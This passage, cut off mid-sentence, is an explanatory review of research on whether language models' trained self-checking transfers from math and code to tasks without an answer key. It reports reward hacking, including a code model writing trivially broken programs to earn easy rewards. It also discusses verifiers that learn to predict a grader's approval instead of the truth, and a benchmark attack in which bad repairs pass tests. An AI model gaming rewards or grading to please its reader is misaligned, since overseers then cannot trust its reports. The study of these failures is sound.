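# Transfer of learned self-verification from checkable to uncheckable domains

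## What is self-verification, and when is work checkable?

Self-verification is a language model's judgment of whether its own output is correct or good, made without seeing the answer. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, such as the systems behind chat assistants. Developers can train a model to check its own work in mathematics, programming and games because something outside the model can establish whether its verdict was right. Essays, advice and research judgments mostly lack such an external check. Researchers don't yet know whether a checking skill learned in mathematics or code helps a model judge an essay. The question matters in practice because people already rely on these systems for both kinds of work.

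A student asks a model to solve 3x + 7 = 22. The model answers x = 5, then checks this by substituting 5 into the equation and finding that 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. A nurse asks the same model whether she should leave the ward for a law degree. It writes a page in favour of the degree, rereads the page at her request, and reports that the advice is sound.

Both checks end in approval. A trainer who has the equation's solution can mark the check as right or wrong, repeat this over a million equations, and reward the model whenever its verdict is correct. Nobody can mark the check on the career advice that way. The nurse may know in ten years whether she is glad she went, but she still won't know how the other path would have turned out. Training on equations may have taught the model a habit that also helps it check the advice, such as looking for the claim most likely to fail. Or it may have taught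 the model only to substitute numbers into equations, which wouldn't help with the advice.

An *answer key* is any outside source that settles whether an output is right, such as a reference answer, a test suite, a proof checker, or the result of a game. A domain (a kind of task) is *checkable* if an answer key exists for it at training time and *uncheckable* if none does. The *source domain* is where a model learned its checking skill, and the *target domain* is where someone then uses that skill. The essay *rethinking verifiability* points out that some coding tasks come with tests anyone can use to check a solution, while a competition problem in mathematics may be checkable only for someone who holds the answer. A model can train on such problems with the key and later have to rely on its own verdict when it faces new ones without it.

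### Confidence, revision and judging others

*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, uses a simple test of self-verification. It shows a model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct or incorrect. The model can err by rejecting a good answer or accepting a bad one. A checker's *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad outputs that it accepts.

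Stating a confidence level is different from verifying an answer, though in practice the two overlap. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and it attaches "60% sure" to every one of them. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying the wrong answers. The usual measure of how well a checker separates good outputs from bad is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random good output above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model that is always 60% sure gets 0.5. A user can turn confidence into a verdict by choosing a cutoff, but only if the confidence varies with the quality of each answer.

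Revising an answer is different from checking it. A model can improve an answer by trying again without having found a fault in the first attempt, and it can recognize that an answer is wrong without being able to produce a better one. It can also report faults that aren't there. Checking whether the reported faults are real and justify the verdict is called *meta-verification*. When a model revises based on its own verdicts, bad verdicts undermine the revision. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six image-reading models on medical questions over five rounds of checking and revising. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the model, while only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

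Judging someone else's work is easily mistaken for the same skill as self-verification. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that filtering answers by the solver's own verdicts helped least, while using a verifier from a different model family helped most. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checking model had produced that answer itself. A good record at grading other systems' essays is therefore only indirect evidence of a model's ability to verify its own work, and probably overstates that ability.

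### Grades of checkability

Tasks differ in who or what could determine whether the work is correct, and when. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing all work into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, and the comparison seems fair.

Work is most checkable when a program can verify the result. A calculator confirms a sum, a test suite runs the code, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks a formal proof line by line. Even these checks can fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. It also cites an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, which found a known-bad repair that passed the tests on 28.5%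 of the sampled tasks. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the intended one.

Games are also at the checkable end, although the result comes only when the game is over. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists win or loss among the outcomes that a program can score. The rules of chess don't determine who stands better after twenty moves, but the final result can serve as a label for every position that led to it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way. Part of its network estimated the expected result from the current position, and training moved that estimate towards the actual result of the game. This is a kind of trained self-assessment, because the estimate concerned the program's own prospects under its own play. One result is a noisy label for one position, since a winning side can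 blunder later, so the method compensates by playing a very large number of games.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, writes in *Verifiability* (2025) that practice requires the learner to be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. The nurse's decision meets none of these requirements, because a career can't be replayed and the choice earns no automatic reward.

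Other work can't be checked by a program, but competent people agree on whether it is correct once they have examined it. A mathematical proof in ordinary prose is the standard example. *Hard2Verify* (2025) relies on this agreement, using human annotators' step-by-step grades of open-ended mathematical solutions as the ground truth. Once collected, such grades can serve as an answer key, so whether work is checkable depends partly on whether someone has already graded it.

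Only later events can settle some questions, and forecasts are the clearest example. In an essay, AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Research ideas may also belong here. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer review is often not enough to tell how much an idea will matter, and that only time and use can.

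Experts may also still disagree after seeing all the available evidence. Economists dispute how many jobs a given rise in the minimum wage would eliminate, though the question presumably has a correct answer. A trainer could use the majority view as the answer key, but the model would then learn to predict that view, and its verdicts would be only as accurate as the majority's.

Last, there may be no fact at all. Which of two elegies is finer? Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to draw this line formally. He calls the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves the reliability ceiling, R\*, and splits what is left over:

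1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u

Here δ_r is the part that more information would remove, and δ_u is the part that no information would remove, because it depends on taste or on the reader. Formal proofs have neither. Medical diagnosis has only δ_r, since more tests could in principle decide it. Creative writing and open-ended advice have some δ_u, and Majumdar calls them unverifiable. This single-author theory measures how far the prompt determines one output. Checking an output is easier, because a checker might recognise a bad poem even though many different poems could be good. Self-verification can therefore still be useful when δ_u is above zero, though δ_u limits what a verdict could be right about.

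A single piece of work usually mixes grades of checkability. The nurse's page of advice might quote a tuition fee, which can be looked up, and make an argument that any careful reader could check. It might also predict that she would finish the degree, and take a side on whether the law is a shrinking profession, which experts disagree about. The advice also depends on whether the new life would be worth the lost years, a question that may have no factual answer. A model could check only the fee and the reasoning, and its overall verdict would read the same as if it had checked everything.

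### Training on an answer key

The grades matter because the main current method of training models to reason uses only tasks that have an answer key. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and updates the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program produces the score by comparing each output with the answer key. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of RLVR: *generation training* rewards a model for right answers, and *verification training* rewards it for right verdicts on answers. Neither extends far beyond tasks with an answer key. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* names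 healthcare, law and business among the fields to which rule-based answer checks do not naturally extend. In these fields, trainers instead use a *reward model*, which has learned from human preferences to score outputs, or a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Both provide a score without establishing whether the output is right. Karpathy writes that progress on tasks with no way to verify success must come from imitation or from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

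### Is checking easier than producing?

Hope for transfer often starts from the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. The best-known recent statement is Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which argues that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: agreement about what a good solution is, speed of checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score. An answer key can create the asymmetry where the task itself has none, as with competition answers, which are trivial to check for someone who has the answer sheet.

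*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three cases in which checking an answer is easier than producing one. For many computational problems, finding a solution takes a search, while testing one takes a short calculation. With facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it. In matters of taste, people can recognise great prose that they could never write. In experiments on the second case, the researchers taught invented facts to models from four families, and the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. But after the researchers changed a fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer to open questions and still confirmed both the new answer and the old one when asked whether each was right.

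Checking can be as hard as producing the work, or harder, and Wei lists some of these cases himself. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. At the extreme, anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

For language models, the more troubling failure is a check that turns into solving the problem again. Substituting a solution into an equation is a different operation from deriving it, so it can expose an error that the derivation hid. But a model checking its reading of a chest X-ray has to look for the same finding in the same image, and whatever misled it the first time is still there. Jin and colleagues found that the six models they tested accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on medical images. When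 the researchers hid the proposed answer and had the models solve the question afresh, the same error, or one compatible with it, came back in 79.0% of the known-wrong cases. These were small open models without special training in checking, so larger or specially trained models may do better. Still, Lu and colleagues saw a matching pattern across tasks. Verification helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and less on questions where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

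*Hard2Verify* had three models check their own solutions step by step. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of correct steps, so the models did better than approving everything, but this result alone doesn't show that they caught most of their errors.

Learning to produce better answers does not by itself make a model better at checking them. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to generate answers to mathematics problems, the answers improved without a corresponding improvement in the models' verdicts on those same tasks. If checking has to be trained separately, and that training needs an answer key, then how well a model checks its work on tasks without a key is a separate question.

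### What a checker is worth

The simplest use of a verdict is to discard work that fails. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, of which 60 are good, and its checker passes 90% of the good drafts and 30% of the bad ones. The user keeps 54 good drafts and 12 bad ones. Now suppose that in a new domain the model writes equally well and the checker still passes 90% of the good drafts, but it also passes 80% of the bad ones.

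| | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts passed (of 60) | 54 | 54 |
| Bad drafts passed (of 40) | 12 | 32 |
| Drafts left | 66 | 86 |
| Share of those that are good | 82% | 63% |

Without a checker, 60% of the drafts would be good. In the familiar domain, the check raises that share by 22 percentage points. Lu and colleagues call this increase verifier gain. In the new domain, the gain is about 3 points, and the user throws out 14 drafts, 6 of which were fine. At a false acceptance rate of 90%, the gain would be zero, because the checker would pass good and bad drafts at the same rate. A false acceptance rate of 80% is plausible, given the 71.0% that Jin and colleagues measured.

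More drafts don't rescue a poor checker. The general formula for the share of good work among accepted drafts is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of drafts that are good, t is the rate at which the checker passes good ones, and f is the false acceptance rate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if a model keeps sampling answers to a problem and submits one that its checker accepts, the chance of submitting a correct answer rises towards this figure and never passes it. For drafts of equal difficulty the ceiling in the example is 82% in the familiar domain and 63% in the new one, whatever the user spends.

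The formula also shows that the share of good work among accepted drafts is a poor measure for comparing domains, because it depends on the mix of good and bad drafts. If the first checker is given harder work, where only 20 drafts in 100 are good, it passes 18 good drafts and 24 bad ones. Only 43% of the accepted drafts are then good, down from 82%, although the checker has not got any worse. The false acceptance rate doesn't change with the mix. But a checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so a comparison must also show that the rate at which good drafts pass has not fallen.

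To test for transfer, researchers can compare a model before and after training on its own verdicts in a source domain, holding fixed the share of good drafts that it passes. The question is whether training that lowers false acceptance in the source domain also lowers it in the target domain. Researchers can express how much of the skill carries over as a *transfer ratio*, the gain in checking skill in the target domain divided by the gain in the source domain, though the numerator is hard to measure without an answer key.

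## How are language models trained to check their own answers?

Training a model to check its answers requires problems, an answer key and a reward, just as training it to answer does. Comparing an answer with the key shows whether the model should have judged it right or wrong, so a trainer can reward the correct verdict without describing what a good check looks like. Chen and colleagues tried verification training alone, with no generation training alongside it.

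### One step of verification training

They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an openly released model family from Alibaba. The models have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each model trained for 1,000 steps on a public collection of mathematics problems, and every step followed the same sequence.

Each training step begins with the current model attempting 128 problems, eight times each. The model therefore practises on the mistakes it makes now rather than those it made 500 steps earlier.

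A program compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong. It ignores the working, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number counts as right. DeepSeekMath-V2 tries to address this problem by training on whole proofs.

Chen and colleagues then discarded attempts that were malformed, were far too long, or had no single final answer. They also dropped every problem the model got wrong on all its attempts, because they judged these problems too hard to teach it much. This probably makes training steadier, but it also means the model never trains on the problems it is least able to solve, which is where a user would most want it to reject its own answer.

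The procedure then picks 128 of the remaining answers, half of them right and half wrong, spread over different problems. Without that balance, most of the labels would be "wrong" early in training and "right" later. If 90% of the answers were right, a model could get 90% of the reward by approving everything.

Finally, the model sees a problem together with one of its own answers and has to say whether the answer is correct. Write ĉ for its verdict and c for the label. The reward is

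r = Verifier(ĉ, c)

where Verifier is a simple rule that compares the two. Taking a match as worth 1 and a mismatch as worth 0, the model earns 1 for approving a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The reasoning that leads up to the verdict earns nothing by itself.

Chen and colleagues' reward thus leaves the model free to check in whatever way works. A model that solves every problem again and compares the results gets the same reward as one that looks for the weak step, provided its verdicts are equally good. *S2R* (2025), an earlier project on self-checking, found that existing models asked to verify an answer tended to re-solve the problem and compare results. To get a check from a fresh angle, *S2R* prompted models to verify answers without re-solving and filtered out the invalid attempts.

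To turn rewards into learning, Chen and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in RLVR. The model writes eight verdicts on the same problem and answer, and the method compares each with the average of its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and A is the *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that verdict and the reasoning before it. Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update makes the text of the six right verdicts somewhat more likely and the text of the two wrong ones much less likely. If all eight verdicts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that case.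 A cap limits how much credit the model can gain in a single update by shifting its probabilities.

### What the training improves

Chen and colleagues measured checking skill by having each model judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The figures are the share of verdicts that were right.

| Model size | Before training | After generation training | After verification training |
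|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Generation training barely improved the smallest model's verdicts, while verification training added almost 17 percentage points. The 3-billion-parameter model got worse at checking when it trained on answering. But the largest model gained 4.4 points from generation training and 5.0 from verification training, a difference too small to give much support to a general claim that learning to answer doesn't teach a model to check.

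Perhaps a large enough model learns to check its answers as a by-product of learning to answer. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test larger ones. The models people use are far larger than 7 billion parameters, so they may not need separate training in checking if this is true.

The table is also only indirect evidence about self-verification, because the solutions came from another model. The paper's direct evidence that a model's answers improve faster than its verdicts on them is a plot of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, in which only verification training improved those verdicts. The table also shows the strongest asymmetry at that size.

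A less expected result was that models rewarded only for verdicts solved about as many problems as models trained on solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on verdicts solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of the problems, in order of size, while those trained on solving scored 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on verdicts scored higher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems (74.7% against 70.9%), but much lower on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition (11.7% against 18.1%).

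One plausible explanation is that a model that checks answers by re-solving the problems gets practice at solving, even though its solutions aren't directly rewarded. The verification-trained 7-billion-parameter model also wrote much less, averaging 1,152 tokens (word fragments) per problem compared with 4,458. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better-aimed checking, but the model may also have written less because it checked less.

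The 1.5-billion-parameter model also wrote many solutions to each MATH500 problem, and its verdicts on them were combined with a majority vote over the final answers. Adding the verdicts raised the verification-trained model's accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% but lowered the generation-trained model's from 54.2% to 53.0%. These changes are small, but in this test each model was judging its own solutions.

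The training problems, the six benchmarks and the solutions in the table are all mathematical, with short answers that a program can compare with a key. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether the asymmetry, or the benefit of verification training, would hold in other domains such as planning.

### Training answering and checking together

Two earlier projects, both published at NeurIPS 2025, rewarded models for their answers and for their verdicts on answers in the same training run. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept a store of the model's recent solutions. Each training step mixed new problems to solve with stored solutions to judge. They removed solutions from the store after a set number of steps so that the model wouldn't be trained to judge work below its current ability.

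They started with a plain reward of 1 for a right verdict and found it ineffective, because right answers soon dominated the store. Where Chen and colleagues later balanced the examples, Zhang and colleagues changed the size of the reward. If the model had solved a problem in G attempts, with G_c right and G_i wrong, the reward for a verdict became

- 2G_i / G for approving a right answer
- 2G_c / G for rejecting a wrong answer
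- 0 for a mistaken verdict

If the model solved a problem in six of eight attempts, it receives a reward of 0.5 for approving a right answer and 1.5 for rejecting a wrong one. The reward is therefore largest when the model rejects a wrong answer to a problem it usually gets right, or approves a right answer to a problem it usually gets wrong.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained to check its own answers solved 83.6% of MATH500, against 81.4% for a model trained the same way on answers alone. It gave the right verdict on 87.2% of its own solutions, compared with 73.2% for the model it started from, judging the same solutions. Much of that gain only brought the model up to the level of a checker that approves everything, which would have scored about 83.6% because that share of the solutions was correct.

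Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 score of 92.8%, which combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that were approved. Out of 1,000 solutions, 836 would be right and 164 wrong. The reported accuracy and F1 fit a checker that approves about 829 of the right ones and 121 of the wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate is therefore about 74%, even after training designed to reward rejections. The same arithmetic gives a similar rate for their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME.

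Even a lenient checker can help choose among answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem and counted each as one vote for its answer, plus a bonus that grew with the probability the model assigned to "Yes, this is correct". For the 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored higher than plain majority voting on MATH500 (87.2% against 86.0%) and the 2024 AIME (26.7% against 23.7%), but lower on the 2025 AIME (19.0% against 21.7%).

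Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, tied solving and checking more closely together. In their method, RISE, the model solves a batch of problems, immediately writes critiques of some of those solutions, and learns from both in a single update. A solution scores 1 if its answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if it isn't in the required format. Each critique must end by predicting that score, and the model earns a reward if the prediction matches exactly. For every 1,024 problems in a batch, there were only 128 checking tasks.

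On five mathematics benchmarks, the jointly trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters correctly judged 74.5%, 74.3% and 69.2% of their own solutions, compared with 26.8%, 35.8% and 46.6% for models trained on answers alone. Answer accuracy barely improved, rising from 41.7% to 42.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Some of that gap comes from the difficulty of the problems. The jointly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 24.4% of them on average, so a checker that rejected every answer could have scored up to 76%, slightly more than the model scored as a checker. On MATH500, where the model solved 54.6% of the problems, its verdicts were right 75.9% of the time, well above what it would have scored by approving or rejecting every answer. This suggests that it had learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on MATH500, but its average score as a checker overstates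 how well.

The 7-billion-parameter models' results on the 2024 AIME show the change more clearly. Out of 1,000 answers, the model trained only to answer would get 121 right and 879 wrong, and 217 of its verdicts on them would be correct. At most, all 217 were on wrong answers, so it misjudged at least 75% of its wrong answers. The jointly trained model would get 125 right and 875 wrong, with 750 correct verdicts. At most 125 of those verdicts were on right answers, which leaves at least 625 on wrong ones, so it misjudged at most 29% of its wrong answers. Some of these misjudgements may be failures to predict the exact score rather than approvals, particularly in the model that had never practised the scoring format. Still, the jointly trained model was much better at judging its own answers.

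Liu and colleagues also tested whether models need to practise checking on fresh solutions, by training another set of models on checking examples collected in advance from a separately trained model. These models' answers were about as accurate, but they were significantly worse at judging their own work. A checker seems to learn partly about the particular mistakes it practises on, so it may be less reliable where mistakes look different.

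Zhang and colleagues mixed the rewards for answering and checking within every training step. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with alternating between phases of answering and phases of checking. The table gives average answer accuracy on their six benchmarks.

| Model size | Answering only | Mixed in each step | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
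| 3 billion | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

Alternating produced better answers than mixing at every size, by one to three points, but this doesn't show which schedule produces the better checker.

*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the reward for the answer to the reward for the verdict leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. The paper, which studies models that work with images as well as text, proposes using the answer reward to change only how the model writes answers, and the verdict reward to change only how it writes its verification score.

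### Using test results to label verdicts on code

For code, a test suite can serve as the reference answer. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 24,000 programming problems. The model writes several programs for each problem, then judges them without seeing the test results. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

The model judges programs in pairs. When Singh and colleagues had an untrained version score programs one at a time, it tended to give nearly all of them full marks. On one problem, 12 of its 16 programs scored 10 out of 10, but only four of them were right. Comparing two programs reveals differences that reading them separately misses, such as a slow method that works on the examples but runs out of time on large inputs.

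In training, the model gives each program in a pair a score, which the method rescales to a value v between 0 and 1. The tests supply the label y, which is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

r = ½ (g_A + g_B), where g = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and g = 0 otherwise

A model that scores a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1 receives a reward of 0.9. If it scores the correct program 0.7 instead, it loses the half of the reward that comes from that program.

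The reward has a cut-off at 0.2 because an earlier version without one taught the model to give every program a middling score. These scores avoided large errors but weren't useful. When both programs in a pair could be wrong, the model also began writing empty or trivially broken programs, because it earned a reward each time it correctly judged a program wrong, and these were easy to judge. Singh and colleagues stopped this by requiring at least one correct program in every pair. Like Chen and colleagues' discarding of hopeless problems, this keeps training stable but means the model never sees a case where everything it wrote was wrong.

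The model chooses its final program by running a tournament among its 16 attempts. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of competitive programming problems, the program it picked was right 53.9% of the time, against 47.4% for a model that had trained to score programs one at a time. The gains were similar on two other code benchmarks. As in mathematics, fresh examples helped. A model that practised on programs written before training began did worse on all the benchmarks.

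The jointly trained model also wrote correct programs more often than a model trained on answers alone, without any selection among the programs. The gains were 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points on CodeContests. Both models used eight attempts per problem, but the jointly trained model spent four of them on writing programs and four on judging.

The tournament results are better evidence of how well a model chooses among its attempts than of how well it judges whether an attempt is correct. A tournament has a winner even when all 16 programs are wrong, so a model could become very good at picking its best attempt and remain poor at recognising that it doesn't work. For work with no answer key, a user often has one draft and wants to know whether to rely on it.

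### Checks that don't change the answer

Models trained on answers alone also appear to check their work. Before giving a final answer, a reasoning model writes a long trace of intermediate steps, which often contains phrases such as "let me verify". Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model has to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model proposes 222 and says it will check. It notes that the number is even and that its digits add up to 6, and concludes that 222 is a multiple of 30. But a multiple of 30 must also end in 0, which the model overlooks both when answering and when checking. The jointly trained model answers 2220 and checks the last digit too.

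In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such checking changes anything. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. A program then checked whether each candidate was correct, so the researchers could see whether correctness changed from one candidate to the next.

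More than 90% of the models' reflections confirmed the previous answer. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These numbers show that rechecking a finished answer seldom corrected a wrong one. They don't show that 90% of the checks were useless, because a good check should confirm a first answer that is right. The measure also starts only when the trace reaches a complete answer, so it excludes any errors the model caught earlier.

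Kang and colleagues then asked what a model learns by imitating traces full of reflection. They made six versions of the traces, cut off after the first through sixth candidate answers, and trained two models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Going from one candidate to six raised final accuracy by about 4 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, so the models had mainly learned to solve problems and had learned very little about correcting themselves.

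An answer that stays the same could still rest on the check, so Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested for cause and effect. They changed the numbers in one step of a trace and measured how much the model's probability of giving its original answer moved. Then they changed the numbers in all the earlier steps and measured how much difference it made whether the step under study was intact or altered. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

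TTS = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement matters for checks because a correct check may have nothing to fix unless an earlier step is wrong. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning it shifts the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was generally lower for larger models, but it was still above 30% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters.

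Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, so these percentages are not the share of self-checks that have no effect. But some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In some cases, the earlier steps contained errors and the check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of such cases by altering the model's internal activity while it processed the check. In those recovered cases, the model had failed to use a check that contained what it needed. The researchers describe their measure as approximate and suited mainly to mathematics.

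However, a later experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that ineffective checking isn't a fixed property of language models. They had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in the opening steps of existing solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue from there. The model trained on verification reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained one, while training on generation helped only marginally. Rewarding a model for correct verdicts therefore seems to make it better at acting on errors in the middle of its reasoning.

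That doesn't overturn what Kang and colleagues found, because the planted mistakes came from GPT-4.1, and models catch other systems' errors more readily than their own. The mistakes also came early in the solution, before the model had settled on an answer it might then stick to. Liu and colleagues found that, among unaltered traces containing words such as "verify" or "recheck", jointly trained models were right 1.7 to 6.5 points more often than models trained on answering alone. But the presence of those words can't show that checking caused the improvement. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in existing models' traces. Doing the same to a model before and after verification training would show whether its checks had begun to affect its answers.

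## What does a model learn when it learns to check?

Verification training rewards a model for reaching the right verdict, however it gets there. At least four skills could earn that reward. The model could solve the problem again and compare answers, test the draft against the conditions stated in the task, read some internal signal of how sure it is, or predict what the grader will accept. A model may well use a mix of these. The mix matters for transfer because the four skills would produce similar verdicts on algebra but quite different ones on a policy memo.

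Suppose a model is asked to solve 2(x − 3) = x + 4. It wrongly expands the left side as 2x − 3 and answers x = 7 instead of 10. The model also writes a memo for a city council on whether to make buses free. The council asked for at most 500 words, a plan costing less than £4 million a year and a comparison of at least two options. The model meets these conditions and recommends free buses, predicting that they would cut car traffic by a tenth. That forecast assumes every new passenger would otherwise have driven, when many would have walked. The model now has to check both drafts.

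### Four ways to earn the reward

A model that checks by solving again would work through the equation from the start, get 10, and reject 7. This works only if the second attempt avoids the first mistake. To check the memo, the model would draft a second one and compare the recommendations. But it would probably make the same assumption about passengers again, and if the two memos disagreed, both might be defensible. Solving again should therefore transfer to tasks that have one right answer and where the model's attempts fail in different ways, but it should help little with memos. Even on questions with a right answer, it can fail badly, as it did in Jin and colleagues' tests on medical images.

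A model can test an answer against stated constraints without finding the correct answer, 10. It puts 7 into the equation, gets 8 on the left and 11 on the right, and rejects it. With the memo, it would count the words, look up the cost, count the options and approve. The habit of listing the requirements and testing each one isn't specific to equations, so it should usually carry over to whatever part of a task someone has written down.

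The traffic forecast breaks none of the council's conditions, so this check would miss it. A model could add its own conditions, for example by asking what the new passengers do now, but thinking of that question takes knowledge of transport that a model doesn't learn from equations.

A model might also detect errors without testing anything. Its internal state while expanding 2(x − 3) may carry a signal of uncertainty about the step, and training could teach it to answer "no" when that signal is present. The same might happen at the memo's traffic figure if the model had learned conflicting information about bus passengers. Transfer then depends on whether many subjects share one signal or each has its own. A model that learned to use a shared signal in mathematics could also use it in a memo. But the signal could only flag errors the model was uncertain about. If most of its training text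 made the same assumption about passengers, there would be no signal of uncertainty at the traffic figure.

In algebra, predicting the grader looks like honest checking. To predict whether a program will accept x = 7, the model has to work out the answer in the key, so it rejects 7 like the others. For the memo, the best predictors of a reader's approval may be a confident tone, tidy structure and a precise number. The draft has all three, so the model approves it. This skill may transfer very well as a way to predict graders, which is a problem because a reader's approval may not match whether the memo is sound.

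### Why good verdicts can't tell them apart

All four skills reject x = 7, and a reward like Chen and colleagues' gives the same total to any two procedures that reach the same verdicts on the training problems. A test on new algebra problems can't distinguish the skills either, because a model that gives the right verdict on 95% of them could be using any of the four.

These skills would sometimes give different verdicts. A model that checks by solving the problem again will approve any mistake it repeats, while one that substitutes the answer back into the problem will catch many of those mistakes. An overall score hides these differences, but a targeted experiment could reveal them. For example, a model that can confirm the factors of a number it can't factorise must be doing something other than solving the problem again.

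It is harder to tell a truthful check from a prediction of the grader's judgement. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that they still show the diamond after it is gone. The system's internal state may contain information about the tampering, so the designers train a "reporter" to answer questions from that state. They train it on cases where people know the answer.

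Two very different reporters would do well in this training. One translates what the system has registered about the diamond, while the other reports what a person looking at the camera footage would believe. Their answers match whenever the person is right but differ when the footage misleads the person, which is when the designers most need the reporter.

A checker trained on mathematics is in a similar position. The answer key is nearly always right, so judging whether an answer is correct and predicting whether it matches the key give nearly the same verdicts. The memo has no answer key, only a reader, who may accept it without noticing the assumption about passengers.

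Grading mistakes could help researchers tell, within mathematics, whether a model has learned to report the truth or to predict the grader. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an audit in which common checkers rejected many answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. A model that reports the truth would approve such an answer, while one that predicts the grader would reject it. However, training on these cases rewards only the model that predicts the grader. This effect is small if the mistakes are rare, but more training doesn't remove it.

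### How probes work

Researchers can also look for the skills inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some fact from those numbers. The usual kind computes

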